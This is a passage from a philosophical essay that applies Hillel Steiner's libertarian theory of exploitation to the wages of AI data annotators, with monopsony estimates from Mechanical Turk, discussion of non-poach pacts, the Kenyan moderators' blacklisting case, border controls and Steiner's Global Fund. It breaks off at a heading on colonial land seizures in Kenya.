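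Steiner can't simply accept the local price, because an injustice may have produced it. If somebody wrongly stops American buyers from bidding for a Kenyan's work, the wage those buyers pay at home becomes relevant. But her hour still wouldn't be worth $15. Americans can charge that much partly because Kenyans can't compete for the same jobs. If they could, the American wage would fall as the Kenyan one rose, and the two might meet at $5. The surplus on an annotator paid $2 would then be $3 an hour, not $13.

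Campaigners also compare pay with a living wage, which Sama put at about $201 a month in Kenya. Steiner's liberal has no agreed account of what people need, so can't use this measure. Someone who has one still faces a practical problem, which the encyclopedia illustrates with a woman selling apples from a stall. A customer who buys one apple surely doesn't have to pay her enough to live on for a day. Her earnings depend on how many apples she sells and how long she works.

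Platform annotators are in the same position as the apple seller. Someone who does ten minutes of work for each of five vendors can't expect each to cover her rent. Dividing the monthly living wage by full-time hours gives an hourly rate of about $1.03, using Sama's estimate and its nine-hour days, but an annotator who can find only 12 hours of work a week can't live on that rate.

The encyclopedia adds that two very poor people can trade fairly even though neither can meet the other's needs, and that a rich man can get an unfair price for his yacht. It suggests using need to judge how urgent a case of exploitation is. Someone who accepts Steiner's measure could do the same and first help the annotators who can't pay their rent.

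### Hours of labour

Marx defined the rate of exploitation as the ratio of a worker's unpaid hours to her paid ones. If an annotator works nine hours, and the things she can buy with her day's pay took three hours of labour to make, then three of her hours are paid and six are unpaid, and the rate is 200 per cent.

The measure needs a common unit of labour, which is hard to find in annotation. A geophysicist checking a model's reasoning and a school-leaver outlining trees may both work for an hour, but their hours are not interchangeable. Using their wages to convert one into the other would assume that the wages were right, which is what the measure is supposed to test.

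The labour theory of value also implies that a thing's value depends on the labour needed to make it now, however long it originally took. If new software cuts the time to outline a photograph from ten minutes to one, the outlines that annotators drew by hand last week lose nine-tenths of their value. And if all workers are equally exploited, Marx's equations imply that businesses which spend the largest share of their capital on labour should have the highest rates of profit. An annotation office should then be a better investment than a data centre. Marx saw that profit rates don't follow this pattern and tried to repair the theory, but economists still dispute whether he succeeded.

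The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen thought the charge of exploitation didn't depend on the labour theory of value. Workers may not create value, he argued, but they do create the things that have value, and capitalists keep part of what those things are worth. This argument avoids the difficulties of measuring labour. An annotator could say that she made the labels and other people got most of the money. Steiner would reply that she sold her work, and that she has a complaint only if an injustice lowered the price.

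### The price in a competitive market

Alan Wertheimer, an American philosopher, proposed a measure much closer to Steiner's. He considers a price fair if the item would fetch it in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side is under undue pressure or knows much more than the other. Both philosophers compare the actual price with an imagined one and don't need objective value, but only Steiner asks how the actual market became uncompetitive.

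Economists had already developed a similar idea for wages. In 1933 Joan Robinson defined exploitation as paying a worker less than her marginal product, which is what the employer gains by hiring her. In a perfectly competitive market this can't last, because another employer would make a profit by offering her slightly more. An employer can keep paying less than the marginal product if workers don't all leave when it cuts their pay. This is called monopsony power, and a company can have it even when workers could go to many other employers.

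Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, a review of the field, define this power by the elasticity of labour supply to a single firm, written η. It is the percentage change in the firm's workforce divided by the percentage change in its wage. If η is 2, a firm that cuts wages by 10 per cent loses 20 per cent of its workers. In a perfectly competitive market η is infinite. In the simplest model, the most profitable wage is

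wage = η / (1 + η) × marginal product.

Suppose a vendor with an η of 2 buys 100 hours of work at $10 an hour, for $1,000. If it raises the wage by 1 per cent to $10.10, it gets 102 hours and pays $1,030.20. The two extra hours cost it $30.20, or about $15 each, because everyone gets the rise. If an hour of work brings in $15, the vendor gains nothing by raising pay above $10, so it pays two-thirds of what an hour brings in.

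### Buyer power on Mechanical Turk

In *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020) found that a buyer on Amazon's Mechanical Turk who cut pay by 10 per cent would lose only roughly 1 per cent of its workers, an elasticity of about 0.1. This suggests that buyers have power over pay, even though anyone can post tasks there and a worker can leave one buyer for another in a few clicks.

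They reached this figure in two ways, which Dube and colleagues (2018) describe in the working-paper version. They first used records of more than 640,000 batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017, showing what each batch paid and how long it took to fill. If workers care a lot about pay, better-paid tasks should fill much faster. But buyers may pay more for longer or duller tasks, which would make a direct comparison misleading. They therefore trained a program to predict pay and filling time from each batch's description and details such as its size and time limit, then compared the parts of each that the program couldn't predict. Batches that paid 10 per cent more than predicted filled only about 0.8 per cent faster.

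They also reanalysed five experiments in which researchers had set pay at random. In three, workers browsing the site saw different rates for the same task, and the elasticities were between 0.05 and 0.11. In the other two, the experimenters offered more work to people who had already accepted a task, and the elasticities were between 0.1 and 0.5. Because pay was random, hidden differences between better-paid and worse-paid tasks can't explain these results, so their agreement with the larger dataset makes the low figure hard to dismiss.

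The table applies the simple formula to these estimates and to the wider range in Caldwell and colleagues' review, where most firms have an η between 1 and 4.

| Elasticity (η) | Source of the estimate | Wage as a share of product | Wage if an hour brings in $15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | Mechanical Turk, accepting a new task, experiments combined | 6% | $0.85 |
| 0.1 | Mechanical Turk, overall result | 9% | $1.36 |
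| 0.5 | Mechanical Turk, continuing with a task, highest estimate | 33% | $5.00 |
| 1 | Firms in general, low end of the usual range | 50% | $7.50 |
| 2 | Firms in general, median | 67% | $10.00 |
| 4 | Firms in general, high end of the usual range | 80% | $12.00 |

The elasticity shows that buyers on Mechanical Turk could pay very little without losing many workers, but it doesn't show that workers actually get 9 per cent of what they produce. Caldwell and colleagues warn against inferring pay gaps from elasticities, because firms also consider other things when they set wages. A buyer may pay more than the formula implies to get careful work or because it thinks a very low rate is unfair, and a minimum wage can stop an employer from using the power it has.

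Doerrenberg, Duncan and Löffler (2023), in *Asymmetric labor-supply responses to wage changes*, ran another randomised experiment on Mechanical Turk and found that workers respond differently to pay rises and pay cuts. A single elasticity may therefore poorly predict how people already working on a project respond when a vendor lowers their rate. Estimates from Mechanical Turk may also not carry over to Outlier or Sama, where a vendor sets the pay for a whole workforce.

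Measuring the product directly would avoid some of these problems, but somebody has to decide what an annotator's product is. Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) observed work at two annotation centres in India and found that clients largely controlled what managers counted. Managers counted output, time and accuracy, but not much of the judgement that annotators exercised. If that judgement is what makes the labels useful, a wage that looks close to an annotator's product on a client's figures may be well below it.

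### One gap and two verdicts

Dube and colleagues think buyers' power on Mechanical Turk most likely comes from workers' personal preferences among tasks. Someone who enjoys transcribing receipts won't switch to outlining trees for an extra cent. Workers may also settle for a task that seems good enough because comparing tasks takes so much effort. Neither explanation involves violating anyone's rights.

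Whether that matters depends on the theory of exploitation. Suppose a vendor pays annotators $4 an hour. The table gives three possible histories of that wage. In the first two, an hour of work brings in $6, and vendors would pay that much if they competed fully.

| Why the wage is $4 | Competitive price | Price without the violation | Wertheimer's gap | Steiner's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators like this vendor's tasks and rarely look elsewhere | $6 | $4 (no violation) | $2 | $0 |
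| An arsonist destroyed a rival that would have pushed the wage up to $5 | $6 | $5 | $2 | $1 |
| Vendors compete fully, but thieves drove thousands of farmers off their land and into annotation | $4 | $6 | $0 | $2 |

In the first history, Wertheimer can say that the vendor underpays its annotators by $2 an hour. Steiner can't, because the annotators have the same tastes and habits in his imagined market, so the wage there is still $4. In the second, both find exploitation, but Steiner puts it at $1 because the rival would have closed only half of the $2 gap. In the third, so many people need work that an extra hour of annotation brings vendors only $4, and they pay the annotators all of it. Nothing is wrong by Wertheimer's measure, but there is a surplus of $2 by Steiner's, because the wage would have been $6 if the farmers had kept their land.

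The estimates from Mechanical Turk are thus evidence of exploitation in Wertheimer's sense. For Steiner, they show only that buyers can pay less than the work brings in. He would need to know how much of that ability is due to a rights violation, which an elasticity doesn't measure.

In the first history, Steiner's verdict seems right if annotators stay because the vendor has made the work pleasant. Part of the $2 is then pay they give up for a job they like, as someone might accept lower pay for a shorter commute. The verdict seems less plausible if they stay because the vendor has made its pay rates too confusing to compare with anyone else's. Steiner could object if the vendor had lied about the rates, but not if it had merely published them in an unhelpful way. Wertheimer could object in both cases, because his market excludes large differences in what the two sides know.

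But Wertheimer's conditions may exclude too much. According to the encyclopedia, information often takes time or money to acquire, and people can fairly profit from it. Universities charge students for it. An annotator who has spent months learning which projects pay well does nothing unfair by using that knowledge to negotiate with a new vendor.

### A specialist on $80 an hour

Leila, a hypothetical geophysicist, earns $80 an hour checking how well AI models interpret mineral surveys. She can easily live on that, and it is more than five times the American annotators' median wage. Under Steiner's test, neither fact affects whether the vendor exploits her.

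If $80 an hour is the most that anyone would have bid for Leila's work with everybody's rights intact, her contract is an exchange, even if the vendor charges the developer $200 for that hour. If another vendor would have paid her $120, but an intruder wiped its servers and put it out of business, she is exploited by $40 an hour. An annotator who gets $2 for an hour that would have fetched $4 if nobody's rights had been violated loses $2, a twentieth of Leila's loss. But that is half the value of her work, while Leila loses a third of hers.

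Now suppose that Leila is the only person who can do the job, and she raises her price to $300. Steiner holds that someone who charges for a unique skill exploits no one. The vendor can't hire another geophysicist, but only because nobody else has learned what she knows. (Steiner does think that people who inherit valuable talents owe part of the talents' value to a common fund. They would owe it to everyone, so the vendor wouldn't be entitled to a discount.) Wertheimer would find the case harder, because it is unclear what the competitive price would be for something that only one person can supply.

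Leila could also be the exploiter. Suppose a second geophysicist would have done the work for $60 an hour but couldn't apply because a thief stole her laptop. The vendor pays Leila $80 when it could have paid about $60, so Leila gains $20 an hour from the theft, even though she may not know about it.

If the intruder and the thief both acted, the vendor has lost a cheaper geophysicist and Leila has lost a better-paying client. Without the two crimes, her price might have been above or below $80, depending on how many hours each vendor wanted and how many each geophysicist could work. Ferguson has argued that in many ordinary deals, too, we have good reason to think past injustice has distorted the price but no way to tell which side has gained.

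## Rights violations that stop other buyers from bidding more

The intruder in Leila's case cost her money by closing the vendor that would have paid her $120 an hour. Steiner's standard explanation of a low wage has the same form. A buyer gets work cheaply because a rights violation has kept out another buyer who would have paid more. (A violation can also leave the worker herself willing to accept less, but that happens by a different route.)

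### Four roles and an auction

In 1984 Steiner used four roles to explain unequal deals. The worker hands over something worth 5X and the buyer pays her 3X. A rival bidder would have paid 5X, but a rights violator stopped him. When four different people fill these roles, the buyer has only accepted a good price. One person can also fill two roles, as when a vendor burns down a competitor's office and is then both the buyer and the rights violator.

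Steiner later turned the story into an auction. In the 1987 version, which Ferguson quotes, he requires that the rival would have outbid the buyer and that a violation of someone's rights prevented him from doing so. In the 2018 version, a thief robs a bidder who would have paid $100, and the item sells for $75, so the seller loses up to $25.

Suppose an annotator ranks chatbot replies for $2 an hour, and a second vendor had planned to open in her city at a fixed rate of $5 and would have hired her. If someone kept that vendor out by violating its rights, the surplus is $3 an hour. The fixed rate matters because a vendor that was merely able to pay $5 might have attracted her with $2.10. Both of Steiner's conditions must hold, as four histories of the same $2 wage show.

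| Why the second vendor doesn't hire her at $5 | Did anyone violate a right? | Surplus an hour |
|---|---|---|
| It chose another city, where rents were lower | No | $0 |
| Thieves emptied its bank account | Yes, the vendor's | $3 |
| Hackers wiped its main client's data, and the client cancelled the project | Yes, the client's | $3 |
| Thieves emptied its bank account, but it had already decided to go elsewhere | Yes, the vendor's | $0 |

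In the third history, the hackers wronged neither the annotator nor the vendor that would have hired her. Steiner's conditions don't specify whose rights must be violated, so the victim can be several steps removed from the annotator. In the fourth, the theft was as serious as in the second, but it cost her nothing.

Her present vendor might say that she has lost nothing by dealing with it, because it would have let her go rather than match a rival's offer of $5. This is a problem for the four conditions listed earlier, which compare her deal with another deal between the same two parties. Ferguson repairs them by comparing her options instead. The theft removed an option she preferred, working elsewhere for $5, and the present vendor gains because she no longer has it. On this version, the vendor exploits her even though the two would have made no deal without the theft.

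The rival must also have been entitled to the money it would have spent. On The Volokh Conspiracy, Steiner says that whether such exploitation is unjust depends on whether people justly owned what they had before the violation. Suppose the second vendor could afford $5 only because it had stolen another company's funds, and the owner took them back. The annotator loses the better offer, but she has no complaint against anyone, because nobody should have been able to make that offer.

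Steiner adds that one exploitation leads to others, because an exploited person has less to spend on other people's work. At $5 an hour, the annotator might have paid a neighbour $1.50 an hour to look after her son, but at $2 she can't, so the neighbour minds another family's children for $1. That family now exploits the neighbour by 50 cents an hour because of the theft that stopped another company from bidding more for the annotator's work.

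### Promises the annotator makes

A vendor's contract can also keep an annotator from accepting better offers. An exclusivity clause forbids her to work for anyone else while her contract lasts. Suppose she signs one for six months at $2 an hour, and in the third month another vendor offers her $5. She has to refuse, and loses $3 an hour for the rest of the term.

On Steiner's account, nobody has violated her rights or the other vendor's, because she owned the freedom to take other work and sold it. But that freedom should count in the comparison of values. If there was a one-in-ten chance of a $5 offer, the promise cost her an expected 30 cents an hour on the day she made it. A contract that pays for her work but not her exclusivity may therefore be worse than it looks. Whether it is exploitative still depends on why she couldn't get better terms when she signed.

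Confidentiality agreements work less directly, because other employers can still bid but lack a reason to bid high. Suppose a vendor pays beginners $2 an hour and experienced annotators $3. A woman who has spent two years on a secret project can't describe it, so the vendor takes her for a beginner and offers her $2.

Nobody is obliged to tell the new vendor about her experience, and she promised her old vendor that she wouldn't. Steiner would therefore find no violation here either, as long as she understood the promise. Amazon screens its recommended vendors for confidentiality agreements, and Silva found no indication that it also screens them for working conditions, but a company doesn't violate anyone's rights by demanding secrecy from its suppliers.

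The verdict changes if a vendor enforces more than the annotator agreed to. Her contract might protect only the client's data, yet the vendor threatens, without grounds, to sue her if she lists the job on her CV. Or the vendor might falsely tell a company that wants to hire her that she is bound to stay. Each can count as a rights violation that lowers her next wage, if Steiner's liberal accepts that people have a right against such threats and lies. An annotator who can't afford a lawyer has little chance of finding out which of the vendor's claims are true.

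### Agreements between companies

Exclusivity clauses bind the annotator, but outsourcing contracts often forbid the client to recruit the vendor's staff. Such a clause could matter a great deal in annotation, because the client pays much more for an hour of work than the annotator receives. If a developer pays a vendor $12.50 an hour and the annotator gets $1.50 of it, the developer could offer her $5 an hour to work for it directly and might still save money.

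The developer promised not to bid for the annotator's work in return for the vendor's services. She never agreed to that clause and may not know it exists. For a libertarian, though, nobody has a right to another person's offer, so the developer takes nothing from her by agreeing not to make one.

The same reasoning applies to vendors that promise not to hire each other's annotators. In 2010 the US Department of Justice accused Apple, Google and four other technology companies of making agreements not to cold-call one another's employees. Competition law treats such pacts as serious offences because they hold wages down, but to Steiner's strict liberal the companies are only deciding how to use their own money.

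This is a weak point in Steiner's theory. If arson closes a vendor that would have paid $5 an hour, the remaining vendors exploit their annotators, even if they regret the closure. If that vendor instead joins a secret pact to keep wages at $2 an hour, the vendors don't exploit their annotators. The annotators lose $3 an hour in both cases, and the pact, unlike the fire, has no other purpose. Someone who thinks the law can give workers a right to competition among employers could call the pact a violation of that right and then apply Steiner's test. But the right has to come from the law or a different moral theory, because it doesn't follow from self-ownership and property.

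Buyers can leave without colluding. In June 2025 Meta announced that it would buy 49 per cent of Scale AI, and Google soon said it would cut ties with Scale, reportedly to keep its plans from a competitor. According to the reports that Silva collected, Google had provided about $150 million, around a fifth of Scale's income. Other clients followed, and a month later Scale said it would cut 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. Scale said there was no evidence that Meta's investment had affected annotators' earnings or opportunities. Even if it did lower their earnings, Steiner's surplus would still be zero, since neither buying shares from willing sellers nor changing vendors violates anyone's rights.

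### The blacklisting claim in Kenya

The best-known allegation that companies in this industry shut workers out of better jobs comes not from annotators but from content moderators, who remove violent and sexual posts from social media. Sama employed moderators in Nairobi to review Facebook posts until 2023. It then gave up the work, and Facebook's owner, Meta, hired another contractor, Majorel. More than 180 former moderators went to court in Kenya, alleging that Sama dismissed them for trying to organise a union and that Majorel then refused to consider people who had worked for Sama.

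Silva reports that Meta has argued it isn't responsible for the conditions of Kenyans hired by an intermediary. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that the moderators could sue Meta in Kenya. That ruling was about jurisdiction, so it didn't establish whether anyone had blacklisted them.

If the allegation is true, Majorel would be the rival bidder, and Steiner's classification of the case would depend on why it made no bid. If its managers didn't want troublesome staff, they were free under strict libertarian rules not to hire them, as any employer is. If Meta told Majorel that it would lose the contract if it hired the moderators, Meta was probably free to do that too. The case would be different if someone had lied to Majorel about the moderators' records, or threatened it with something worse than losing a client.

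Kenya's constitution also gives workers the right to join a union, and a company that punishes them for exercising that right arguably violates it. As with overtime pay, this right counts in Steiner's test only if the law can create the kind of rights the test depends on.

A blacklist also does the most damage when it leaves a moderator with no work, but this isn't exploitation under Steiner's theory, because she has sold nothing and so no buyer has gained from her loss. If she then takes an annotation job at $2 an hour when Majorel would have paid her $3, the annotation vendor gains $1 an hour, and it exploits her if the blacklist violated a right. The moderators' real losses are hard to estimate because they depend on how many of them Majorel would have hired and at what wage.

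### Taxes, licences and payment rules

Governments can block a bid more openly than companies can. Steiner writes on The Volokh Conspiracy that classical liberals and libertarians look for exploitation only in markets that the state restricts, for example with tariffs, licensing requirements and sales taxes. They think these measures take away part of people's endowments, because owning money includes deciding the terms on which to spend it.

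Steiner's example is a 10 per cent sales tax. A buyer would pay up to $100 for an item, but with the tax it would cost him $110, so he withdraws. Someone else buys it for $90 and pays $9 in tax. Steiner concludes that the tax cost the seller $10 and that the second buyer gained $10 of surplus value.

Steiner's figures don't quite support his conclusion. The first buyer could have beaten the $90 offer by offering $90.90 and paying $9.09 in tax, which is still within his $100. The second buyer spends $99 in all, so most of what the seller lost has gone to the state. A tax on annotation could likewise cut what an annotator receives without giving her vendor anything. Steiner would need to show that the tax removed a better bidder and that the buyer kept the difference.

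Licences fit Steiner's theory better. Suppose a government requires foreign vendors to have a licence to hire people, and refuses one to a vendor that would have paid $5. The existing vendors go on paying $2 and keep the $3 difference. If a company has a right to hire willing adults with its own money, the refusal violates that right and makes all the existing vendors exploiters, whether or not they lobbied for the rule or had even heard of it.

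Licensing can also raise an annotator's pay. If the law allowed only licensed doctors to judge a chatbot's medical advice, a doctor could charge more because nurses couldn't compete. On strict libertarian premises, she would then be exploiting the developer. If the developer itself insists on doctors, nobody has unjustly kept nurses out, and her fee is what the developer is willing to pay for her qualification.

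Rules about moving money can shut out buyers too. The Egyptian annotator whose pay went through PayPal to a post-office card was paid that way because the banks had stopped dealing with PayPal. The banks violated no right if this was a commercial decision. But if the state had forbidden them to deal with PayPal, a libertarian would object, and any vendor that gave up hiring Egyptians as a result would be a blocked bidder. American sanctions also prevent US companies from buying most services from people in Iran. An Iranian who labels data for a local firm may earn less because American vendors can't make her an offer. Whether that firm exploits her depends on whether the United States may limit its companies' trade this way, which has nothing to do with how the firm treats her.

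### Steiner on borders

Border controls affect far more potential bidders than any licence does, but they are an awkward case because most annotators can work for an American company without crossing a border. Silva cites a survey by Fairwork, a research project on platform work, which found that people in poorer countries had substantially worse conditions than those in richer ones, even when they did the same tasks for the same client at least as well. But a vendor that chooses to pay less in Kenya has not stopped other buyers from paying more.

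Border controls mainly stop the annotator from working for employers who need her there in person, such as a café or a care home in Chicago. These employers don't buy annotation, but they would hire her for other work, and the vendor would have to pay her more if it had to compete with them. Whether this makes the vendor an exploiter under Steiner's test depends on whether a state may keep her out.

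Steiner answered that question in a 1992 essay on migration, and Loewe (2022) explains the reasoning in *Fronteras, propiedad, e intrusión*. A state's authority over territory can come only from landowners who have agreed to put their land under its control. Locke thought they could never withdraw their land after agreeing. Steiner calls this a theory of magic dates, because owners would have the right to leave on one day and lose it the next. In his view, they can leave with their property at any time. Unless they have agreed otherwise, they can also invite anyone they like onto it, and the state may not stop a guest because she is foreign.

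But the owners can agree otherwise. Steiner imagines people who own cottages beside a lake and share some facilities. Each contract of sale lets the owners collectively veto the sale of any cottage to an outsider and buy it themselves for less than the market price. Such a community may turn away every newcomer and in effect tax anyone who leaves. A state could do the same if its citizens validly owned their land and had all accepted such terms.

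Steiner thinks existing states meet neither condition. In his view, everyone in the world is entitled to an equal share of the value of natural resources, so landowners owe compensation to everybody else. Since they don't pay it, their titles aren't valid, and a state can't get authority over land from people who don't own it. According to Loewe, Steiner concludes that any border control today is unjust. Even if the landowners did pay, a state they had never agreed to join couldn't prevent one of them from hiring a foreigner.

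The cottage owners' consent is hard to interpret. Loewe reports the philosopher Kieran Oberman's objection that people who may leave a state with their land at any time, but don't, seem to accept its rules, including those on immigration. If so, a state could restrict immigration without a written agreement. Steiner might reply that staying put is weak evidence of consent when no actual state lets people leave with their land.

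In *Libertarianism and Immigration*, Todea (2010) argues that the comparison with cottages also fails where settlers took the land by force, as in the United States and Australia. To the rightful owners, the present residents are trespassers or visitors, with no better standing than the immigrants at the border. Todea doesn't think that any improvements the residents have made to the land fully justify keeping others out.

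If Steiner is right, a border guard who turns the annotator back violates somebody's rights. The guard uses force against her, though she has done nothing wrong, and stops the café owner from hiring her with his own money. Her vendor in Nairobi then pays her less than it otherwise would, and the difference is the amount by which it exploits her. If citizens did own their country as the cottagers own their lakeside, the café owner would have accepted the other citizens' veto, just as a developer might promise not to hire a vendor's staff. Her wage in Nairobi would then not be exploitative on that ground.

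Other critics think borders help transnational companies exploit poor workers because people who can't leave a poor country are easier to dominate. *Transnational Capitalism and Feudal Privilege* (Blog of the APA, 2021) draws on republican political philosophy, which objects to one party having unchecked power over another. Like Vrousalis, these critics can object to that power without working out what anyone would have bid.

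### What the same worker would earn in a rich country

*The Place Premium* (Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett 2009) measures how much a worker's pay depends on where she works, using data on more than two million wage-earners in 43 countries, including the United States. It compares people in the United States with people elsewhere who were born and educated in the same country. The people compared are of the same sex, have the same years of schooling and work experience, and live in the same kind of area, urban or rural. For example, the paper compares a Filipino working in the United States with a similar Filipino at home, rather than with an American. It also adjusts wages for what money buys in each country.

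Fuller's *More Evidence of the Place Premium* reports a study's estimates that Peruvians could earn more than twice as much in the United States, Filipinos more than three times and Haitians more than seven times. In an earlier version of that study, Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett (2008) found that a moderately educated Nigerian man with a formal job in a city would raise his wage by several hundred per cent by moving there.

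People who emigrate may be unusually able or determined, and might have earned more than their neighbours had they stayed. Clemens and colleagues tried five independent methods of correcting for such differences, and found that ignoring them could overstate the gain significantly but usually did so only modestly. In *Bounding the Price Equivalent of Migration Barriers*, Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett (2016) calculated a lower bound for men with few skills, finding that the barriers to working in the United States were equivalent on average to more than $13,700 a year per worker. That is at least $6.85 an hour over a 2,000-hour working year.

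Even if Steiner is right about borders, he couldn't take that figure as the surplus, because it includes the effects of natural barriers, such as distance and language, which would remain if borders were open. Puerto Ricans may live and work anywhere in the United States, yet Clemens and colleagues estimate that the same worker earns about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much on the mainland. A gap of roughly that size may persist even where people are free to move.

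The estimates also describe what one more migrant would gain if everyone else stayed put. If many people moved, wages would fall where they arrived and rise where they left. As a rough illustration, suppose a Filipino annotator earns $2 an hour at home and could earn $6 in the United States, a gap of $4 after adjusting for prices. Suppose also that free movement narrowed the gap until the American wage was 1.5 times the Filipino one. If the American wage stayed at $6, she would earn $4 at home, and her surplus over her current wage would be $2. If the American wage fell to $4.50, she would earn $3 at home and her surplus would be $1.

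Even these smaller figures are uncertain for annotators. The data covered people with formal jobs, while many annotators are freelancers, and annotation pay can move differently from other wages because buyers already hire across borders. Still, the gaps are large enough that free movement could plausibly raise many annotators' pay much more than a new local vendor would. If closed borders are unjust, they probably account for more exploitation in Steiner's sense than blacklists and restrictive clauses combined.

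### Zwolinski and Steiner on low-paid contracts

Zwolinski's defence of sweatshops applies to annotation contracts with little change. Ferguson sets it out in steps, which come down to four premises:

1. If giving poor people nothing violates none of their rights, then giving them something doesn't either.
2. Giving them nothing violates none of their rights.
3. A sweatshop contract gives them something.
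4. There is no exploitation without a rights violation.

Zwolinski concludes that sweatshop contracts aren't exploitative, except when sweatshops use violence or threats, which violate workers' rights. He also rejects Ruth Sample's complaint that low-paid work degrades people. He accepts that employers use workers as a means to profit, but argues that nearly everyone who trades uses others this way, and that it is disrespectful only without their consent.

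The third premise is often true even of very bad jobs. Ferguson takes an example from Robert Ross's study of Chentex, a garment factory in Nicaragua that supplied American shops. Its workers earned 30 to 40 cents an hour, less than 1 per cent of the retail price of the jeans they sewed. One former worker lived in a shack with cardboard walls and a dirt floor. But garment workers there could earn nearly twice the country's average income, and people valued the jobs highly.

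Steiner shares the fourth premise, so he can't answer Zwolinski by pointing to the shack. Ferguson attacks the first premise on Steiner's behalf with two cases. In the first, lightning destroys a woman's house, and a stranger who could have ignored her helps her a little. Few people would say that he wrongs her. In the second, an arsonist burns the house down, and she sells a family heirloom for $100 to someone other than the arsonist, though she would otherwise never have sold it for less than $10,000. The buyer has given her something, but Ferguson thinks she was entitled to much more.

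Ferguson's reply works best when the worker is the victim of the earlier crime, as the owner of the heirloom is. It doesn't obviously help the annotator whose better-paying vendor lost its money to thieves who took nothing from her. Steiner's answer in her case is simpler. Zwolinski's first three premises show at most that her contract violates none of her rights. The fourth is that exploitation requires a rights violation, but it doesn't require that the contract itself be the violation or that the worker be the victim. The thieves violated the vendor's rights, which is enough for Steiner's test. Zwolinski's conclusion follows only if he reads the fourth premise more narrowly than Steiner does.

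He could insist on the narrow reading and say that a buyer who violates nobody's rights can't be an exploiter. Then the two philosophers would disagree about how a violation must be connected to a contract to make it exploitative. Ferguson instead emphasizes what counts as a violation, and therefore which rights people have. Most libertarians agree about theft and arson, but they disagree about land. Robert Nozick lets people claim unowned land if nobody ends up worse off than before or if they compensate those who do. Steiner requires them to pay what the land would fetch in a competitive market, so he finds violations that Nozick doesn't.

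The difference matters for the woman in Nairobi because a closed border kept the café owner from hiring her. A libertarian who thinks American citizens validly own their country and have agreed to close it will say that nobody wronged the owner. Steiner will say that the state wronged the owner, and that the vendor paying her $2 gains from that wrong. They could agree about her hours, her wage and what the café would have paid, and accept all four of Zwolinski's premises as he words them, but still disagree about whether she is exploited.

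## Losses that lower the wage a worker accepts

The border guard in Steiner's argument lowers a Kenyan annotator's wage by keeping the café owner in Chicago from hiring her. Someone can also lower her wage without stopping anyone from hiring her. If a thief empties her savings account, she needs money sooner and will accept less from whichever vendor is hiring.

In 1984 Steiner didn't count this as exploitation. He said a violation of the seller's own right to land would explain a theft, and he reserved "exploitation" for cases like that of the rival bidder. He later changed his mind. On The Volokh Conspiracy he imagines refusing less than $95 for something he is selling, until a robbery lowers the least he will accept to $85. He then sells for $90, and he counts the $5 shortfall from $95 as exploitation by the buyer.

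Even in 1984, Steiner would have said that the buyer exploited the seller if the thief had robbed a higher bidder. It would be strange if the seller lost this complaint because the thief robbed him instead. The 1984 view does have some merit, because the seller already has a claim against the thief. If the thief returned the money and compensated him for everything that followed from the loss, that would cover the $5 too, so calling the sale exploitation may seem to count one loss twice. But the thief and the buyer gain different things. The thief has the seller's money, while the buyer has paid $90 for an item that the seller wouldn't otherwise have sold for less than $95.

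The same reasoning applies to annotation. Suppose an annotator would refuse to rate chatbot replies for less than $3 an hour if she had everything she is owed, but accepts $2 because she doesn't. By Steiner's method, the vendor exploits her by $1 an hour, even if no other vendor ever considered hiring her.

Poverty can therefore affect Steiner's verdict, but only if it results from an earlier wrong. If Joyce has no savings because her last employer kept her wages, and she would otherwise have held out for more pay, the new vendor exploits her. If she spent her savings on a wedding, the vendor doesn't exploit her, even though she needs the money just as much. The wrong must also lower the wage she would accept. If somebody stole her bicycle but she would have taken the job at $2 anyway, the theft adds nothing to her complaint against the vendor.

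### What Steiner thinks each person is due

Stolen wages are an easy case because everyone agrees that Joyce should have had them. Steiner thinks people are owed much more than most libertarians think they are. In his view, each person owns herself, has a claim to an equal share of the value of the world's natural resources and of what the dead leave behind, and can demand redress for past violations of her rights.

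Self-ownership gives an annotator the title to her own labour. Libertarians usually say that people also own what they make. Steiner (2009) points out in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources* that this seems to imply that parents own their children for life, since parents make their children, often with a lot of work. He answers that parents also use genetic information, which nobody made, so the rule for natural resources limits what they can claim, and their rights over a child end when the child grows up.

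Natural resources matter to Steiner because all other property comes from them. People make a laptop from metals and oil, using tools made from other metals. Nothing gets made from nothing, as he puts it, so an owner's title to a made thing can be no better than the titles to the things that went into it. He compares this with Queen Elizabeth's title to the English throne, which depended on William the Conqueror's. If the first owners of a piece of land had no right to keep all its value, the title to anything people later made from it, which could include a data centre, is flawed.

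Locke allowed people to take unowned land if they left "enough and as good" for others. Nobody can do this once all the land has an owner. Steiner argues that owners can still share its value by paying what their natural resources are worth into a Global Fund, which is divided equally among everyone in the world. Owners pay the value of the bare site and keep the value of anything built on it.

Suppose the world had two countries of ten people each, and the bare land brought in $1,000 a year in the first and $200 in the second. The fund would collect $1,200 and pay each of the twenty people $60. People in the first country would together pay in $1,000 and get back $600, while people in the second would pay in $200 and get back $600. But a landlord in the second country whose sites brought in $150 would still pay $90 more than he received. The fund moves money from people with a lot of natural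 wealth to people with little, wherever they live, so some people in Nairobi would also pay in more than they received.

The payment could come as a monthly income or all at once. *Capitalism, justice and equal starts* (Steiner 1987) suggests that it could be a single payment when a person comes of age. In 2009 Steiner again favours a lump sum, since people differ in how much risk they like and how soon they want to spend. This choice affects who counts as exploited. If an annotator received her whole share at 18, invested it in a shop that failed, and took a $2 job at 25 because she was broke, she would already have received what she was owed, so her vendor wouldn't be exploiting her on this ground, however low the wage.

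Unlike most libertarians, Steiner wouldn't let the shopkeeper leave her remaining wealth to her children. According to Ferguson, his reason is that the dead have no rights, so there is no valid right of bequest, though a state might honour wills for practical reasons. Steiner therefore says on The Volokh Conspiracy that everyone has an equal claim to the value of dead people's estates, as they do to the rent of land.

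Steiner regards the payment as redress, not charity. He thinks that people's basic rights are all negative, so others have a duty to leave them and their things alone but no basic duty to help. An owner who keeps more than an equal share of natural resources shuts other people out of places they would otherwise be free to use, and the payment is redress for this. Steiner's test for exploitation requires a rights violation, and this one doesn't depend on anybody having robbed the annotator or her ancestors. Since no Global Fund exists, landowners violate the rights of everyone who holds less than an equal share, and they do so again every day that they don't pay.

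### Colonial land seizures in Kenya

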